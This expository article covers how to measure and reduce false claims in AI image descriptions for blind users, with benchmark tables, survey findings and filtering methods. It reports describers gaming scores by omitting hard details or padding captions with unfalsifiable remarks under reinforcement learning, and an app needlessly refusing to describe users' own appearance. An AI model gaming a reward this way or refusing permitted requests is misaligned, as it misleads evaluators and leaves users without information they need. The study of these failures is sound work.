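Sharing the values made the result worse than no correction and produced an interval that excluded the true value. Separate values removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but it gave a lead three times the true size. In mathematics, where the judge seemed about equally good on both models, the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were practically tied. Each describer therefore needs its own gold set, and a narrow lead needs particular caution.

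The pass rate can also change within a description. *CLOSE* (2026) examined models that check the objects in their own captions. With the same threshold throughout the caption, the models wrongly rejected 5% to 18% of the real objects in the first fifth and 30% to 50% in the last fifth. Other judges may be steadier, but the risk is serious. If a tester measures *s* as 0.95 on short descriptions but it is 0.85 on long ones, a describer with a true score of 95% comes out at 80%. The gold set should include claims from every part of the descriptions, in proportion to how often they occur.

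### Scoring higher by saying less

The mug description would score 100% if it left out the drug name, the spoon and the time of day. Omitting whatever is hard to see can also raise the score, even if that is the small print a reader needs most.

The method in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) works partly in this way. It deletes the first sentence of a caption that the image does not support strongly enough, along with everything after it. For the older model LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 21.9% to 10.9%, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell only from 7.1% to 5.8%. Much of the first improvement must therefore come from captions mentioning fewer objects.

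Training against hallucination can have a similar but milder effect. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) trained the same model to prefer corrected answers, and the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.9% to between 25.1% and 26.9% on one benchmark. Coverage also fell, from 51.7% to about 50%. This drop is small, but it would not show up in a test that measured only hallucinations.

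Measuring coverage requires a list of what the picture contains. For the mug photograph, a tester might list eight facts: there are two mugs, one is blue, one is red, they stand on a wooden counter, there is a medicine box, it holds paracetamol, the dose is 500 mg, and the box shows an expiry date. The original description gets six of these right, while "Two mugs stand on a wooden counter" gets two.

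| Description | Visual entailment accuracy | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| "Two mugs stand on a wooden counter" | 100% | 25% | 40% |

The harmonic mean of accuracy (*a*) and coverage (*b*), 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), is low if either score is low. It is useful for ranking, but the two separate scores are more informative because readers differ in how much detail they would give up for accuracy. The denominator of the coverage score is also worth checking. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) defines coverage as the share of real objects among the objects the model mentioned. As worded, this definition measures accuracy, so a caption that correctly names a single object could score 100%.

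#### CapProbe

CapProbe, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, measures coverage with questions. It has 346 pictures and 25,650 multiple-choice questions, about 74 per picture, on the background as well as the main objects. Two models wrote the questions, and three annotators spent 200 hours checking them. A language model then reads only the caption and answers each question, or chooses a fifth option if the caption doesn't contain the answer. This gives three numbers:

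$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{all questions}}}_{\text{overall accuracy}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{answered}}}_{\text{effective accuracy}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all questions}}}_{\text{coverage}}$$

The table shows five of the 13 describers.

| Describer | Tokens per caption | Effective accuracy | Coverage | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
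| GPT-4o | 173 | 94.5% | 36.4% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 93.9% | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 93.4% | 58.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 93.2% | 67.7% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 93.3% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

GPT-4o ranks first of the 13 models on effective accuracy alone, although its captions answer barely a third of the questions. Effective accuracy differs little between the models, while coverage varies by a factor of two. But greater coverage also brings more errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions led to about 51 correct answers and 3.7 wrong ones per picture, compared with 25 and 1.5 for GPT-4o. Someone browsing holiday photographs would probably prefer Gemini's captions, but someone who has to act on each detail might not.

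Effective accuracy differs from visual entailment accuracy because it misses invented objects that no question covers. It also depends on the model that reads the captions, which can misread them or guess the right answer. Huang and colleagues therefore call it a proxy. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write CapProbe's questions, which may have given Gemini's captions an advantage.

#### BalCapRL

A model can easily learn to say less, even when it is rewarded for coverage. *BalCapRL* (May 2026) trained a small Qwen model with rewards for the share of its claims that were correct, for covering the facts in a reference caption, and for good prose. Without any control on length, the average caption length dropped from 131 to 81, and a combined measure of correctness and completeness fell from 43.3 to 39.0.

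The captions still shrank to a length of 80 with an upper limit on length. When the researchers also withheld the prose reward from captions less than half as long as the reference, the average length rose to 203 and the combined measure to 52.0. Including coverage as one term in a sum may therefore be too weak to prevent omissions, and setting a minimum can work better. A test could, for example, rank only the describers that reach a set level of coverage.

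Models can also pad their captions with remarks that are hard to prove false. *BalCapRL* requires that a person be able to point to what a claim mentions. Without this rule, the model described three stone blocks as a reminder of nature's enduring beauty and filled a long paragraph in the same style. If a score counted such remarks as supported, they would raise the average just as trivial claims do.

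### Weighting errors by severity

A weighted score lets important claims count for more. If claim *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *v*ⱼ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, then

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose the drug name and the dose each have a weight of 3 and the other eight claims each have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 14.

| Unsupported claims | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
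|---|---|---|
| Drug name, spoon, morning | 70% | 9/14 = 64% |
| Drug name, morning | 80% | 10/14 = 71% |
| Spoon, morning | 80% | 12/14 = 86% |

The last two descriptions have the same unweighted score, but the weighted one separates them by 15 points, before rounding 14.3.

The denominator must be the sum of the weights. The FaithScore formula allows a weight for each claim but divides by the number of claims, which makes no difference in FaithScore because Jing and colleagues set every weight to 1. With the weights above, the formula would give the original description 9/10, or 90%, and a perfect description 140%.

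Choosing the weights is harder than applying them. In a November 2026 paper, Alqahtani and colleagues use a three-level scale. A minor error (1 point) is local and leaves the main scene intact, a moderate one (2) changes part of the scene, and a major one (3) concerns a central object, count, action or relation. Under this scale, a wrong drug name on a small box could well be minor and an invented spoon moderate, so the invented spoon would count for more than the wrong drug name.

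The severity scale was designed for training, in which the model must prefer the corrected answer more strongly when the error is more severe. Its designers state that it is not a calibrated measure of real-world risk. Using the scale did not clearly improve training. Of three models trained with it, one had the lowest hallucination rates on one benchmark, but the other two invented objects in more of their answers than a model trained without it. On another benchmark, ordinary training did about as well as all three.

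Weights based on consequences are more useful for a score. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), a test on battlefield first aid, gives a weight of 3 to errors about bleeding, airways and breathing, 2 to errors about access to a vein or protection from cold, and 1 to errors about paperwork. Its score is the average weighted error per answered question, so it can exceed 1, and a model that answers nothing has no score. The paper therefore recommends reporting coverage and the unweighted error rate alongside the score.

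The people who will rely on the descriptions should set the weights for errors, because they bear the consequences. For medicines or street crossings, they may want advice from a pharmacist or a mobility trainer. The developer of a describer would benefit from light weights for its typical mistakes. *VIABLE* (2026), a test of judges for blind users' assistants, uses a model to rank each answer's failures, such as misread text or unsafe advice, by severity. This ranking adapts to the situation, but it may not match the users' priorities.

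Whoever sets the weights should assign them to kinds of claim, such as medicine names or the number of people, before seeing any verdicts. The tester can then recalculate the score with two or three other plausible sets of weights. If the describers' ranking changes, it depends partly on the choice of weights. Heavy weights also widen the margin of error, because a few claims then account for most of the score.

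### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for scores that come from a model's verdicts, and Miller recommends giving the number of groups next to the number of items. Adapted to image descriptions, a report of results should state:

- the describer's version, the prompt, the source and number of the pictures, the number of claims and the average number per description
- the counts of supported, contradicted and undecided claims, and how the score treats undecided and hedged ones, so that readers can apply another rule
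- the splitter and the judge, with their versions and prompts
- whether the score averages by claim or by picture, with an interval from resampling whole pictures
- the raw score and any corrected one, the method of correction, and whether the interval includes the uncertainty of the gold set
- the size of the gold set, how the tester chose it, and *s* and *c* for each describer, with intervals
- coverage, and who made the list of facts behind it
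- the share of descriptions in which people found no unsupported claim
- any weights, who set them and when, next to the unweighted score
- for a comparison, the difference on the same pictures with its own interval

If *s* + *c* − 1 is small or clearly differs between two describers, Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable number. The justified conclusion may be that the test could not tell the two describers apart.

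## What blind users risk when a description is their only source

If an app identifies a box of paracetamol as ibuprofen, a sighted user can see the mistake on the label, but a blind user who has only the app's description may take the wrong tablets.

The describer's error rate is the same for blind and sighted users, but blind users act on more of the errors. Suppose a blind person and a sighted person each rely on three details a day from an app, and 2% of those details are false. Each gets about 22 false details a year (3 × 365 × 0.02). If the sighted person notices 95% of them and the blind person notices half, the sighted person misses about one a year and the blind person misses 11.

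Users can investigate the mistakes that older access technology makes. A screen reader that mispronounces a word does so every time, and the user can go through the word letter by letter, according to SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026). But a false image description reads fluently, and the user has no underlying text to check it against.

### How many people say errors have hurt them

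The American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, has published detailed figures on use and harm. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, March 2026) reports a survey of 1,735 US adults who used AI at least occasionally, conducted between July and October 2025. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition, and 368 were blind or had low vision. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, August 2026) looks more closely at the 622 respondents who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud.

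| | Blind or low vision (290 users) | Sighted (332 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Use it to read text | 93% | 60% |
| Use it to describe scenes | 78% | 44% |
| Use it to describe photographs | 78% | 42% |
| Use it to describe videos | 39% | 40% |
| Use it at least once a day | 51% | 9% |
| Say a mistake has hurt them | 21% | 9% |

The survey asked whether a mistake had ever hurt people or made their life harder, so the last row includes inconveniences as well as real danger. The 21% represents 61 people and has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Blind users rely on these tools far more often than sighted users, which probably explains part of the difference between the two groups. They may also use them more for medical and financial documents.

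On the other hand, people can't report mistakes they never noticed, so the true share of blind users harmed by errors could be well above 21%. The respondents were also unrepresentative of the population. About 72% of the full sample had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who had given up on AI altogether did not take part. The March report counted 106 people harmed by visual descriptions, while the August report counted 90, probably because the later analysis excluded respondents whose other answers showed they did not use the tools.

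### Why false details go unnoticed

The best-known early study of this problem is from 2017, when automatic captions were short and often wrong. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues observed six blind or visually impaired people going through social media posts. The participants trusted the captions a great deal. When a caption did not fit the rest of a post, they filled in details that would reconcile the two. For example, someone might explain a caption about a surfboard under a politician's post by imagining a campaign stop at a beach.

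The researchers then tested the effect of wording in an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Wording that emphasized how likely a caption was to be wrong made participants more willing to blame the caption for the mismatch.

In later work, descriptions were much better and users trusted them more, but their trust did not always match the accuracy. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence and then answered questions about it. About 92% of the 551 opening descriptions contained no hallucination. In an earlier study, the same group used an older captioning model, and only 32% of its descriptions were fully accurate. Participants in the new study rated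 their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

The answers to their questions were much less reliable than the opening descriptions. The table covers the questions that could be answered from the photograph.

| Result | All questions (549) | Questions about text or graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but true | 63% | 41% |
| Contained false information | 22% | 35% |
| App abstained | 11% | 18% |
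| App ignored the question or failed | 4% | 6% |

Excluding questions the app didn't answer, 26% of all answers and 46% of answers about text contained something false. This is probably because the opening description could cover anything in the image, while a question might require reading small print. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones probably make fewer such errors. But scoring only opening descriptions will still miss the answers that people are most likely to act on.

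Accurate opening descriptions can also lead users to trust these weaker answers. One participant gradually stopped checking the app's answers because so many had turned out to be right. The few low trust ratings typically came from people who discovered an error right away, by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted.

A University of Maryland study also found that whether blind users caught errors depended on what they could check. For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI, the describer in the Be My Eyes app, 55 in the lab and 363 during ten days of everyday use. Participants often caught answers that contradicted something they knew, but a few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which were difficult to verify.

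In the Foundation's survey, disabled users were more likely than non-disabled users to call visual descriptions "mostly accurate" (56% to 46%), but less likely to say the same of automatic captions of speech. Silverman and colleagues take this as a sign that disabled people detect errors more easily in captions than in visual descriptions. That is plausible, but more than a third of the disabled people who used visual descriptions were sighted, and the gap shrank to 59% against 52% in the August analysis. Blind users may also rate descriptions more generously because the alternative is often no description at all.

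### Medicine and food

One respondent to the Foundation's survey asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medicine. The answer was to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent noticed the error because there were no tablets, and now plans to confirm such information with a person.

A believable error is more dangerous than an absurd one. The app in the diary study also got medicine doses wrong, for example by confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so the listener couldn't tell from the answer alone that it was wrong. The language prior can make such errors more likely.

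Be My AI gave one Maryland participant an expiry date of February 2024 for a bag of salad, and she knew the salad couldn't be that old. If the date had been wrong by only a week, she might have believed it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also found wrong temperatures, times and quantities in cooking instructions, which a cook may not notice until the meal is ruined or undercooked.

Another participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould. The app said there was none, but a friend standing nearby saw some. Unprompted descriptions rarely mention what is absent, so a test based on them would seldom check an answer like this one. If people will use a describer to check food, the test should include questions about mould, damage and allergens, with some pictures in which the correct answer is yes.

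### Forms, prices and money

Another survey respondent used AI to read tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. A person checked the AI's output and found errors that would have caused serious mistakes in the tax return. An error on a form can do more harm than one in conversation because the user signs the form, and months may pass before anyone questions it.

One blind job applicant used ChatGPT to describe the pictures in an automated test, but its descriptions kept changing. The applicant thinks this may have contributed to not getting the job. The applicant could at least tell from the changes that something was wrong, but would have had no such warning from a single false description.

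Blind users can catch a wrong price if they know roughly what an item costs. Be My AI gave a Maryland participant a price of $699.90 for a dog bed. He asked whether it was $69.99, and the system then gave the correct figure. Someone who didn't know what dog beds cost would have had no reason to ask. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the model had processed the image again or simply repeated his figure.

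### Streets and hazards

Outdoors, a user may have only seconds to question an answer, and a photograph can be out of date by the time the app describes it. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 106 people with different degrees of visual impairment. When asked about problems with AI tools, some said the tools fail to recognise hazards. Others mentioned wrong directions, misread signs and shadows described as obstacles.

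In the diary study, about a third of the app's answers to location questions contained false information, though this is a rough estimate because there were only about 20 such questions. Participants used the app to find a hotel room door, test a crossing light and locate a railway station entrance. One participant went to the wrong seat on a plane after the app misread the number, which caused confusion during boarding but no danger. Misreading a bus number or a crossing signal could have worse results.

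Be My AI's terms state that it is not a mobility aid, but nearly 10% of interactions in the Maryland diaries included a question about where something was or how to get oriented. The warning may protect the company, but testers should base their tests on what people actually ask.

### Appearance and shared pictures

People also ask about clothes, make-up and photographs of themselves. Getting a colour wrong rarely causes physical harm, but it can be embarrassing, and the person may never find out about the mistake. One Maryland participant told Be My AI that she was the woman in the blue and white striped dress, then asked about her boots and earrings one by one to make sure she looked good in the photograph. Identifying herself by her dress reduced the risk that the model would describe someone else.

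Blind users also risk being refused an answer. The app in the diary study repeatedly declined to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, while two others got answers about their own appearance without difficulty. A refusal contains no false claims, so a score based only on claims does not reflect the missing answer.

*The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions On Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2017) notes that blind and partially sighted people have a strong presence on social networks. When someone posts a picture after hearing only a description, the audience can see every mistake that the poster can't. Omissions may matter more than errors. For example, a description of a smiling family can be entirely correct but leave out a letter on the table that shows their home address, and the poster may then publish the address without knowing it.

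The risk is real because private material is common in these pictures. In the diary study, 91 of 551 entries (16.5%) contained sensitive content such as medical or financial details, personal data or faces.

### Confident answers without evidence

A describer can protect users from some of these errors by abstaining when a picture does not show enough to answer the question. GPT-4o did abstain in the diary study, but most of its refusals to read text concerned content it treated as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it still tried to give a confident-sounding answer. It also applied its privacy rules inconsistently, refusing to read the details on one participant's letter but reading out another's in full, including his salary payments.

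Karamolegkou and colleagues tested twelve open models on tasks based on their survey: describing pictures, answering questions about them, reading photographed braille, recognising objects in videos and answering questions about videos. Some of the video questions could not be answered from the recording. When asked what was written on a parcel in one such video, a model answered "Amazon" anyway. Many parcels do have "Amazon" on them, so a blind user would have little reason to doubt the answer.

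An English test score is weak evidence that a describer is safe to use in another language. The researchers translated 500 questions from blind people into 34 languages. PaliGemma, the most accurate model in English, fell from 76% to 17% in the other languages, partly because such models often answered in English whatever the language of the question. Qwen2-VL did best in the other languages but reached only 45%, compared with 62% in English. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and current commercial ones are probably much better.

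In April 2026, the science journalist Hildebrandt (2026) interviewed Anders Søgaard, one of the study's researchers, for *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*. Søgaard said that the hardest questions often receive the most confident answers, even when the picture does not contain enough evidence. The accuracy scores don't measure how certain answers sound, but the diary study's finding about unreadable text supports him. A confident guess is a nuisance for a sighted user, but it may leave a blind user with no sign that they should take another photograph or ask someone.

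### Why people accept some error

In the survey by Karamolegkou and colleagues, 87% of respondents used AI for visual help or would consider it. The 9% who declined gave reasons such as doubtful accuracy and the lack of a personal touch. For most people, a describer that sometimes makes mistakes is still worth using, because their usual alternative is to ask someone, wait or go without the information.

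Independence is one of these reasons. A professional athlete in the diary study used the app to check that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. Another used it for weeks while moving house, to identify boxes and find what he had packed. A third asked about the buttons above his plane seat. The answer was inaccurate but helped him start to make sense of them, and he said such access could be "really life-changing".

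An app is also available at any hour, and users can keep asking it questions without tiring a helper. Early services that sent photographs to sighted volunteers were often slow to answer. Live video calls are faster but still require another person. According to SmarterArticles, 19 blind people interviewed in 2024 valued Be My AI because its descriptions were more thorough than those sighted helpers usually gave.

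Privacy concerns can lead people to prefer either an app or a human reader, depending on what the app does with their pictures. When Hanuschock and Silverman asked about reading sensitive papers, 60% of users preferred AI to a human reader if the tool did not save or share the pictures. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users still preferred it.

Whether some error is acceptable depends on what the user will do with the answer. A wrong detail in a description of the view from a plane window does no harm, and someone who enjoys the description may not care. The respondent with the skin medicine still saw a use for AI, but not for reading medicine labels. That distinction is sensible, but to make it, users need separate error rates for doses, prices, directions and the other things they ask about.

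User satisfaction is a poor substitute for these rates. In the Maryland diaries, participants reported that 286 of 363 interactions (79%) ended successfully after only a few exchanges. This shows that Be My AI is useful, but a participant who believed a false answer would also have reported success.

### What a support score leaves out

A description can have a visual entailment accuracy of 100% and still fail the person who asked for it.

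**Relevance** is the most obvious gap, because a description can score perfectly by making only true claims, even if none of them help the user. Be My AI did not let users ask a question with their first photograph, so they had to listen to a general description first. In the Maryland diaries, participants entered a median of 10 words per interaction and received 160, which take 48 seconds to hear at 200 words a minute. One participant who was looking for her television remote wanted the app to say only that it wasn't in the picture, so that she could quickly take another one.

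The value of a claim also depends on context. A photograph of a woman outside a church may illustrate an article about the woman or one about the church, and readers of the two articles need different descriptions. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) argue that scores that ignore context do not reflect what blind readers need. Their version of CLIPScore addresses relevance by taking the surrounding text into account, but it still has CLIP's difficulty telling true claims from false ones.

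Cultural knowledge is another kind of context. Karamolegkou and colleagues inspected 100 captions from the two best models on pictures with cultural content. About a third were accurate but generic and left out names, symbols or foreign scripts. One model described a South Korean 500-won coin as elegant, with a bird in flight, but left out its value, which a person needs to know to pay with it.

**Omitted hazards** barely affect the scores. A Maryland participant who wanted to pick up a box of soup asked whether there were cups of liquid near it, because she didn't want to knock one over. A description that located the soup correctly but left out a full cup nearby would lose no more coverage than if it had left out any other object. The tester can catch these omissions by listing the hazards in each picture beforehand and reporting separately how many the description mentions.

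Even a hazard that the description mentions may be difficult to avoid. A pedestrian who hears "A car is parked on the right side of the street" does not know how far away the car is or whether it blocks the path, even if the description is true. Similarly, Be My AI often gave positions within the photograph, such as "top left of the image", when participants wanted positions relative to their own hand or to an object they had already found.

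The wording and length of a description are largely matters of individual preference. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked eight blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions of streets and indoor spaces in South Korea. In the first round, six participants compared descriptions by small open models with versions revised by GPT-4o mini. They rated how afraid each description left them, whether they could act on it, whether it contained enough information, how concise it was and how good it was overall.

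Participants mostly preferred the small models' descriptions and found GPT-4o mini's too cautious or repetitive. They liked descriptions that began with an overview and then gave details. Ratings for sufficient information varied widely and correlated at only 0.33 with the overall rating, so more facts did not reliably make a description better. In a second round with four people, preferences depended more on whether a human had verified the description's accuracy than on whether it contained an explicit safety statement.

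Eight people are too few to show what most blind users want, and they rated descriptions of scenes they were not walking through. But the other studies also found that individuals differed clearly. One Maryland participant, who had lost his sight later in life, wanted exact shades of colour, while another, blind from birth, wanted only broad categories. A participant in the diary study called phrases such as "warm setting" manipulative because she did not want an app to tell her how to feel. A developer could easily add such phrases to please sighted raters.

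Sighted people are unreliable judges of blind users' priorities. An and colleagues had sighted annotators decide which requests a blind person might plausibly make about each scene, and two annotators agreed only 62% of the time. Testers should therefore get the questions for each picture from blind people and have blind people rate relevance, wording and length. They still need someone who can see the picture to check the facts, because a blind rater may give the highest mark to a description that is clear and concise but false.

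## Ways to catch a false claim without seeing the picture

Blind people who use describers already check the answers. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people how they do it. They retake photographs, compare tools and ask other people. Earlier research adds touch and the other senses, and attention to details that don't fit the setting, such as an accordion in a kitchen. Each check catches different errors:

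| Check | Can catch | Usually misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retake the photograph | Errors caused by blur, glare or bad framing | Errors the model makes with any photograph of the object | A new photograph and another description to listen to |
| Ask again | Errors that vary from one answer to the next | Errors that come back every time | Another answer, with no sign of which one is right |
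| Compare apps | Errors specific to one model | Errors that the models share | Switching apps and remembering both answers |
| Use touch or context | Wrong shapes and sizes, objects that make no sense in the setting | Print, colours and anything plausible | Touch needs the object at hand, so it can't check online pictures |
| Ask a sighted person | Most errors | That person's own mistakes | Waiting, and less privacy and independence |

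A different answer to a reworded question doesn't always reveal a mistake. Gemini said some clothes didn't really match when someone asked whether they matched, but called the outfit a fairly standard casual combination when the question was whether they went well together. The new question should leave out the answer the user suspects, because a model may repeat it.

Comparing apps helps only if they run on different models. At the time of the study, Be My AI ran on GPT-4o, which ChatGPT also offered, so agreement between the two would have been weak evidence that a description was correct.

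Touch can settle a disagreement between two descriptions when a third description can't. One participant said that if one model calls a bottle square and another calls it round, he can pick it up and find out. Checking a description against its context is less dependable. Chen and colleagues cite research in which blind people noticed only about half the errors of an object-recognition tool. Asking a sighted person is still the best way to check a dose or a tax form.

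### Showing where descriptions differ

Chen and colleagues built a tool that automates the comparison. It asks three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to describe the same picture three times each. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine descriptions into claims and groups those about the same detail. The tool can present the result in three ways:

- **A list** gives all nine descriptions in full.
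- **A variation-aware description** combines them into one text and joins conflicting details with "or". A table might have "a marble or glass or wood top".
- **A variation summary** sorts the content into agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned.

Each participant judged descriptions of nine difficult pictures, including maps, blurred photographs and an outfit. They received a single description for three of the pictures, the list for another three, and both combined versions for the other three. They had four minutes per picture to point out claims that were false, speculative or a matter of opinion. The 15 participants made 45 judgments in each condition.

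| | Single description | List | Combined versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined versions as with a single description, while mistaken flags fell from 21% to 11% of the total. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of variation to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. Thirteen found the list too much to process with a screen reader.

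The 4.9-fold rise probably overstates how much better people became at spotting errors. The study counted the claims people flagged rather than the share of errors they caught, and nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. The study also deliberately used difficult pictures. With easy pictures, lower trust could lead people to reject correct descriptions.

The more serious limit is that people relied almost entirely on disagreement between the descriptions, which was the reason for 97 of the 101 flags with the list and 112 of the 118 with the combined versions. One participant doubted a correct figure for Romania on a map because only some descriptions included it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a false claim looks well supported when all the models agree on it.

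Comparing answers from several models does not catch the errors they share. If three models each misread the dose in 10% of photographs of medicine, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in only one photograph in 1,000. But if glare makes all three read the same wrong number in 5% of photographs, they will agree on a false dose in one photograph in 20, and comparing their answers will miss half of each model's errors. Shared errors are also likely when models rely on the language prior, because they learned from similar text. A new photograph from another angle may expose an error that further descriptions of the old one would repeat.

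### Removing claims that fail a check

A system can also check a description before the user hears it. Researchers have tested the three methods below on benchmarks, but not with blind people.

The first method removes claims that the picture doesn't seem to support. *A Glance Is All You Need* compares several describers with CapMAS, a system that works in five steps:

1. Generate five descriptions of the picture.
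2. Merge them into one.
3. Split the result into claims.
4. Have a vision-language model check each claim against the picture.
5. Write a new description from the claims that pass.

The paper's own method, SimLoss, tries to get the same benefit from training. It trains a describer so that its internal representation of a picture matches a separate model's representation of the same picture better than those of other pictures. The finished describer then writes its text in one pass, without a separate check. The test used 400 pictures with long human descriptions:

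| | Claims supported | Questions answered correctly from the description | Average length | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 78.8% | 60.0% | 348 words | 8.7 seconds |
| CapMAS | 84.7% | 60.0% | 190 words | 115.3 seconds |
| SimLoss | 84.9% | 59.9% | 115 words | 5.8 seconds |

Both methods removed more than a quarter of the false claims without a measurable loss of coverage. However, the questions used to measure coverage may not include the small details that shorter descriptions omit. Across all eight methods compared, the share of questions answered correctly stayed between 59.5% and 60.2%, although average description length varied by a factor of three.

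About 15% of the claims in CapMAS's final descriptions were still unsupported, though the paper gives the figure as 24% in another passage. One reason is that the filter depends on the accuracy of its judge. The paper cites a study in which language models used as judges accepted about 96% of valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A filter that caught 25% of unsupported claims would raise the share of supported claims from 79% to only about 83%.

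CapMAS takes nearly two minutes, which is too slow for a street crossing but may be acceptable for reading a letter. SimLoss is fast, but it can't flag which of its remaining claims are doubtful. With either method, the user doesn't know what is missing. If a check removes a doubtful drug name, the new description should mention that the box has a name the system couldn't confirm. Otherwise the user may not think to take another photograph.

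### Filtering to a chosen error rate

CapMAS has no set limit on how many false claims remain. Conformal filtering adds one by using labelled examples to choose how strict the filter should be. Atabuzzaman and colleagues published a version called IntroConformal in September 2026. It works as follows:

1. Collect descriptions of 400 pictures from one describer, split them into claims and label each claim true or false.
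2. Ask the same describer whether each claim is true, and record its yes/no score.
3. Try a cut-off. Remove every claim that scores below it and calculate the share of false claims among those left in each description. If no claims are left, count the share as zero.
4. Average these shares over the 400 descriptions and add a safety margin, because 400 examples may be luckier than average.
5. Repeat this for every possible cut-off and keep the lowest one for which the average plus the margin stays within the target.
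6. Apply that cut-off to claims about new pictures.

If *R* is the average share of false claims, *n* the number of pictures, *α* the target and *δ* the accepted chance of failure, a cut-off passes when

$$R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha$$

With 400 pictures and a *δ* of 0.1, the margin is 5.4 percentage points. To meet a 10% target, the filtered descriptions must therefore average at most 4.6% false claims in the labelled set.

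This test would be sound for a single cut-off chosen in advance, but the method may try up to 20,000, and one could pass by luck. Correcting for this raises the guaranteed limit from 10% to 17%. The limit applies, with at least 90% confidence, to the average share of false claims left in descriptions of similar pictures.

The guarantee covers only the average error rate, so every remaining claim in a particular description can still be false. It also no longer holds if the developer updates the describer or if users' photographs differ from the labelled ones. None of the three test collections (everyday scenes, close-ups of birds, dogs and cars, and scanned receipts) consisted of blind people's photographs. Models also wrote most of the labels, and if they made systematic mistakes, the true error rate could exceed the limit.

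The table shows the results on 100 new pictures of everyday scenes.

| Describer | False claims left (average) | False claims removed | True claims removed for each false one | Descriptions with nothing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.4% | 97% | 1.4 | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 6.5% | 95% | 2.4 | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 3.7% | 94% | 4.6 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.5% | 85% | 4.2 | 0% |
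| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.6% | 79% | 7.6 | 0% |

The filter removed most of the false claims, but it removed a larger number of true ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which made few errors, it deleted more than seven true claims for each false one. The filter kept only two of the six claims in LLaVA-1.5's pizza description: that the pizza was on a white plate on a dining table, and that it had olives. It correctly removed the cups and a person in the background, but it also removed a real wine glass, which scored 0.927, below the cut-off of 0.940.

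Empty descriptions lower the average error rate because they count as having no errors. Among LLaVA-1.5's non-empty descriptions, the average was 7.2% (5.4% divided by 0.75). An older filter based on CLIP left 57% of that model's descriptions empty and had an average of 10.2%, or 24% among the rest. Comparisons of such filters should therefore also include the rate for non-empty descriptions.

Careful labelling leaves fewer descriptions empty. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues reversed a random 5% of the labels, the share of empty LLaVA-1.5 descriptions rose from 25% to 54%. A developer could also use a strict cut-off for doses and prices and a looser one for scenery, with a separate set of labelled examples for each.

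### Declining to answer

Describers often answer even when they receive no usable picture. Researchers call such an answer a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) blame the usual training data, in which every question comes with a suitable picture, so the model never learns what to do without one.

The TIDE method first trains the component that connects the vision encoder to the language model to match questions with the right pictures. It then trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each with four pictures: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The model learns to answer when given the right picture and to decline when given any of the others.

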